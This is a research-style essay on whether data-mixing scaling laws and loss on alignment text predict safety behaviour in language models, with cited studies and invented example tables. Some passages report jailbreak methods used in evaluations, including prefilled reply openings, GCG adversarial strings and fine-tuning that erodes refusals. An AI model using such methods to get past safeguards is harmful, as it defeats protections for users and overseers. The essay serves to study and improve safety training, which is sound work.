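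Ye and colleagues trained models on 32 mixtures of code, books and web pages. They fitted the formula to 24 of these and used it to predict the losses for the other eight. The average error was 0.037 for code, 0.007 for books and 0.008 for web pages. Always guessing the midpoint of the observed losses would have given errors of 0.88, 0.13 and 0.10.

The researchers then used models with 70 to 410 million parameters to choose a mixture for a one-billion-parameter model. With that mixture, the larger model needed 73% of the training steps to reach the same loss as with the default mixture.

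The formula predicts a loss for each source of text, and later work has mostly extended that kind of prediction. *Scaling Laws for Optimal Data Mixtures* predicts loss from the model's size and the number of training tokens as well as the mixture. *Explaining Data Mixing Scaling Laws* (2026) compares several laws by the test perplexity of models trained on mixtures chosen with each law. *Capacity-Aware Mixture Law Enables Efficient LLM Data Optimization* (2026) also tests its mixtures on capability benchmarks. Loss, perplexity and benchmark scores are useful targets, but they don't measure refusals or honesty.

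A team should also check the fitted formula on a mixture it didn't use for fitting. Chen, Hu and colleagues (2024) found in *Aioli* that existing mixing methods often set the values in their formulas inaccurately. The experiment with code, books and web pages also changed the shares in steps of 12.5 percentage points, much larger than the difference between 0.1% and 1%.

### Where likelihood works well

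For capabilities, likelihoods from small models can be a good guide to which data to use. In *DataDecide*, Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025) trained models on 25 data recipes at 14 sizes, from 4 million to 1 billion parameters. They used three random seeds, which set a model's initial weights and the order of its training data. For every pair of recipes, they checked whether small models' results correctly predicted which recipe would produce the better one-billion-parameter model. Decision accuracy is the share of these predictions that were correct, and guessing would give 50%.

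Ranking the recipes with 150-million-parameter models ordered about 80% of pairs correctly, based on average scores across ten multiple-choice tests. Eight methods that extrapolated from several model sizes did no better for the same compute.

In small models, the average probability of the correct answer predicted the better data mixture at least as well as the share of questions answered correctly. Likelihood measures like this reached over 80% decision accuracy on several tests with 0.01% of the larger model's compute. The multiple-choice tests were a favourable case, because the larger models' answers were also scored by likelihood. But the measure also raised decision accuracy on two programming tests from about chance to 80%.

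It failed on two mathematics tests, where decision accuracy stayed close to chance. The small models predicted with over 80% accuracy which larger models would give correct solutions a higher probability, but not which would solve more problems. So even for capabilities, likelihood at a small scale can predict likelihood at a larger scale without predicting performance.

Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025), in *Signal and Noise*, studied why some benchmarks are better than others for choosing data. They defined signal as the difference between the highest and lowest scores among a group of models, divided by the average score. Noise was the standard deviation of a model's score over its last few training checkpoints, again divided by the average. Across benchmarks, the signal-to-noise ratio correlated at 0.79 with decision accuracy, while neither signal nor noise alone predicted it well.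 Switching from accuracy to a measure such as perplexity often improved the ratio.

Loss on alignment text would probably have a high ratio too, because it should change steadily with the proportion and vary little between checkpoints. But a high ratio only means that a score separates models reliably, not that it measures the right thing. A score that precisely measured how well models had learned a writing style could have an equally high ratio.

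### Why behaviour is harder to predict

A model that hasn't learned the answer to a chemistry question can't reliably give it in any context, so learning the answer usually raises the model's score. But a model can often write both a refusal and a compliant answer, and the context determines which it writes.

In *Beyond Safe Data*, for example, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) trained models with 135 million parameters on text about what invented drugs do. For one model, they removed every statement that named a drug as a way to cause a particular injury, but kept statements about each drug's side effects.

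After post-training, the model refused direct requests for a drug that would cause an injury. But the researchers also tried starting its reply for it, either with "The" or with a marker reading "Safe". With the more effective opening, it gave a correct harmful answer 30.6% of the time. The model had worked out these answers from harmless text.

### What a fall in loss confirms

Ye and colleagues also fitted their formula to five broad sources of text. Most values of t_ij were small, and the loss on each source depended mainly on how much training text came from that same source. But training on dialogue, for example, helped models predict internet text, and training on code and mathematics made them worse at predicting prose.

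Loss on alignment text should fall as a team adds more text of the same kind to the training mixture, since training directly reduces the loss on such text. A fall confirms that the model has learned from the added text, but the loss would fall whether or not the model's behaviour had changed. It is still a useful check, because if the loss doesn't fall, the team may have made a mistake, such as letting a filter remove the new documents.

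### Two recipes with the same loss

In this invented example, a team compares two data mixtures. One adds first-person dialogues in which an assistant refuses harmful requests, and the other adds third-person articles about AI systems that refuse such requests. The team measures each model's loss on a held-out set that is half dialogues and half articles, then counts how often each model refuses harmful requests in a chat.

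| Share of alignment text | Loss, either recipe (nats per token) | Refusal rate, dialogues | Refusal rate, articles |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 2.10 | 5% | 5% |
| 0.1% | 2.00 | 18% | 6% |
| 0.3% | 1.92 | 42% | 7% |
| 1% | 1.85 | 70% | 9% |

A mixing law fits these losses very well. With r as the share of alignment text, the curve

L = 1.845 + 0.255 exp(−450r)

comes within 0.01 nats of all four values. It could probably predict the loss at 0.5% too, but it is the same curve for both recipes, so it can't help the team choose between them.

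Rank correlation, which compares the order of the models on two measures, can hide the problem. Within each recipe, models with lower loss always refuse more. Across all seven models, counting the shared model with no alignment text once, the rank correlation between lower loss and more refusals is still 0.68. This correlation comes from the proportion of alignment text, which affects both measures. At any given proportion, the two recipes have the same loss, but their refusal rates differ by up to 61 percentage points.

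Reporting the loss separately for each kind of text would help a little. At 1%, the model trained on dialogues might have a loss of 1.70 on dialogues and 2.00 on articles, with the figures reversed for the other model. The team would then know that the models had learned different things, but not which of them refused more.

### How safety behaviour responds to the proportion

Behaviour curves can look quite different from loss curves. Minder and colleagues varied the share of safety conversations in post-training from 0 to 60%. Adding even a small share made jailbreaks much less successful, but shares above 5% brought only modest further gains. The models' choices in moral dilemmas hardly changed at any share, so a single loss curve couldn't have predicted both results.

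Li and colleagues inserted short verdicts into the training text, each labelling the preceding passage as safe or unsafe, and varied how often the verdicts appeared. They trained models with 360 million parameters, using the same spacing in pretraining and post-training, then attacked them with GCG, which searches for a string of text that makes a model comply with a harmful request. The table shows how often the models complied with requests from two sets.

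| Maximum words between verdicts | Complied, DirectHarm4 | Complied, AdvBench |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 4.4% | 0.7% |
| 200 | 29.8% | 22.0% |
| 300 | 24.2% | 30.7% |
| 1,000 | 6.4% | 23.8% |

On DirectHarm4, the model with the fewest verdicts complied almost as rarely as the one with the most, while the two in between complied much more often. Chance differences between training runs may explain part of this. The model that complied with 6.4% of the requests also failed to refuse 60.9% of them, so its low compliance rate is less reassuring than it looks. Small models sometimes write something irrelevant or incoherent, which counts as neither refusing nor complying.

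Researchers have started looking for more general laws. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) calls its results "first preregistered measurements" in its subtitle. Preregistering a study means committing to predictions or an analysis before seeing the results, which makes it harder to present a pattern found afterwards as a successful prediction.

### Testing the measure before relying on it

A team that wants to use loss to choose between recipes should first run a smaller experiment that measures both loss and behaviour. The experiment needs controls that show why the loss fell. For each recipe, the team can train one model on misaligned text and another on neutral text, both in the same style as the recipe. If the recipe consists of articles about AI systems that refuse harmful requests, the misaligned articles could describe systems that comply, and the neutral ones could describe new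 kinds of farm machinery.

Suppose the team gets these losses on held-out articles about well-behaved AI, with 1% of the training tokens coming from the added text.

| Added text | Loss (nats per token) |
| --- | --- |
| None | 2.10 |
| Neutral articles | 1.95 |
| Articles about misaligned AI | 1.88 |
| Articles about aligned AI | 1.85 |

The aligned articles reduced the loss by 0.25 nats. Neutral articles in the same style reduced it by 0.15 nats, and articles about AI systems behaving badly in the same situations reduced it by 0.22 nats. The 0.07 difference between these two controls comes from writing about AI systems in these situations, and only the remaining 0.03 nats depend on whether the AI behaved well. Tice and colleagues used a misaligned control of this kind, though they compared choices rather than losses.

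The held-out text should also come from other authors and genres. If one language model wrote both the training and test documents, a lower loss may mostly come from learning that model's style. The team could add refusals written by people, replies from unrelated models, and, if the training data consists of articles, interviews or meeting notes. It should also keep whole scenarios out of training, because a new document about a familiar scenario is a weak test.

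Each mixture needs several training runs with different seeds. Magnusson and colleagues found that accuracy on most of their tests had a standard deviation between seeds of up to 2 percentage points. With that much variation, two equally good recipes trained once each would differ by more than 2 points about half the time. With three runs each, their averages would still differ by that much about a fifth of the time. In the invented example, the rise in refusals from 5 to 9% might be due to seed variation.

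When training with several seeds takes too much compute, the last checkpoints of a single run can show which tests are noisy. Heineman and colleagues trained 20 one-billion-parameter models, varying the initial weights in ten and the data order in the other ten. Benchmarks that varied more between these runs also tended to vary more over the last checkpoints of a single run. Averaging scores over these checkpoints reduces the noise. But the benchmarks tested capabilities, and safety behaviour could vary more between runs.

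The team should then calculate the rank correlation between loss and behaviour in two ways. The correlation across proportions within one recipe shows whether loss can help decide how much of that text to add. With only four proportions, two unrelated measures would put them in the same order one time in 24. To choose between recipes, the team needs the correlation across recipes at the same proportion, and must test more than two recipes to calculate it. Six recipes would give 15 pairs, enough for a rough estimate of decision accuracy. If that accuracy is close to 50%, loss doesn't help choose a recipe.

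The team should also write down a prediction before measuring behaviour. It could use half the recipes to estimate how refusal rates change with loss, then predict the rates for the rest. A team that had studied only the dialogues in the invented example would predict a 70% refusal rate for the articles at a loss of 1.85. The actual rate is 9%, so the team would find the problem before using the measure to choose data for a large model.

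For two recipes, this experiment could use 11 mixtures: one without added text, three proportions of each recipe, and a misaligned and a neutral control for each recipe at 1%. Training each mixture with three seeds would take 33 runs. A common estimate of training compute is six operations per parameter per token. By that estimate, 33 models with one billion parameters and 20 billion tokens each would take about a sixth of the compute of one base model in the study by Tice and colleagues. Testing another recipe at one proportion would add three runs.

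### Do small models rank recipes correctly?

The approach assumes that a recipe that works better in small models will also work better in large ones. The survey *Data Mixing for Large Language Models Pretraining* (2026) describes this as the core assumption of RegMix, a popular method for choosing mixtures. Ye and colleagues are more cautious and cite work in which the ranking of recipes changed with model size and the number of training tokens. The 80% decision accuracy in DataDecide suggests that the assumption often holds for capabilities but fails for about one pair of recipes in five.

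The evidence is mixed on whether safety results from small models hold in larger ones. Li and colleagues found that adding safety verdicts made models more resistant to attacks at every size they tested, from 135 million to 4 billion parameters. But Minder and colleagues found that early reflections barely affected risky choices in smaller models and had a large effect in bigger ones. If its budget allows, a team should therefore repeat the comparison at a larger size with two or three recipes, including one that looked weak in the small models.

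### Affordable alternatives

If the loss fails these tests, a team can still compare models without running a full assistant evaluation. Scoring matched pairs of responses by their log-odds takes the least compute. In the invented example, if every reply either refuses or complies, the log-odds of refusing rise by 3.8 with dialogues and 0.6 with articles. The scores would show this difference, which the loss missed, as long as the team scores the replies in the same chat format it uses to measure refusals.

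This comparison may be noisier in small models. In DataDecide, the probability of the correct answer alone was often a better guide at small sizes than measures that also accounted for wrong answers. Those measures did as well or better only as the models approached the target size.

Researchers can also sample text from the base models. Li and colleagues tested models with 1.7 billion parameters before any post-training, using JB-Completions, which turns harmful requests into openings for the model to continue. The standard model produced harmful completions 9.89% of the time, compared with 2.92% for a model trained on text with safety verdicts. A version that added short hints linking one passage to the next lowered the rate to 1.01%.

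This test measures what the model writes, so it can detect safe behaviour that loss on refusal text would miss. Every passage labelled unsafe in the training data ended with a stop marker. The model could therefore learn to break off a harmful text without writing a refusal, and its loss on refusal dialogues might not change.

But detecting differences between low rates takes many samples. A team would need about 190 independent completions from each model to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between 9.89% and 2.92% at the usual 5% significance level. Detecting the difference between 2.92% and 1.01% would take about 820 from each.

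The third option is to give each base model the same short post-training and then test its behaviour. This takes the most compute of the three, but it can change the conclusion. Li and colleagues compared models trained with safety verdicts in pretraining, in post-training, in both or in neither. All the models also had ordinary safety examples in post-training. The researchers attacked the models with GCG and by supplying the first 20 characters of a harmful answer. The table shows how often the models complied.

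| Verdicts in pretraining | Verdicts in post-training | Supplied opening | GCG, DirectHarm4 | GCG, AdvBench |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No | No | 64.2% | 21.2% | 35.7% |
| Yes | No | 65.5% | 22.4% | 60.2% |
| No | Yes | 17.7% | 4.9% | 7.4% |
| Yes | Yes | 7.5% | 2.9% | 1.6% |

Verdicts in pretraining had clearly helped the base model on the completion test. But after ordinary post-training, that model was no better than the standard one at resisting attacks, and it was much worse on AdvBench. The benefit appeared only when post-training also used verdicts. Even then, most of the improvement came from post-training, since using verdicts in post-training alone reduced compliance with a supplied opening from 64.2% to 17.7%.

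If a training recipe depends on a special format, a team should test it with and without that format in post-training, and include a model that sees the format only in post-training. The behaviour test must also be hard enough to separate the models. When Li and colleagues simply asked for harmful information, their standard model, their model with verdicts at both stages and SafeLM all had attack success rates close to zero.

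If the final model will go through further training, the short post-training should include some of that training. *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* suggests that fixed refusals may be easy to overwrite in later fine-tuning for the same reason that models learn them quickly. After Minder and colleagues fine-tuned their finished models on 60,000 chemistry examples, the success rate of direct harmful requests rose from about 2% to between 20 and 60%, depending on the model. When they mixed in 3,000 of the original safety examples, the rate stayed at about 2%.
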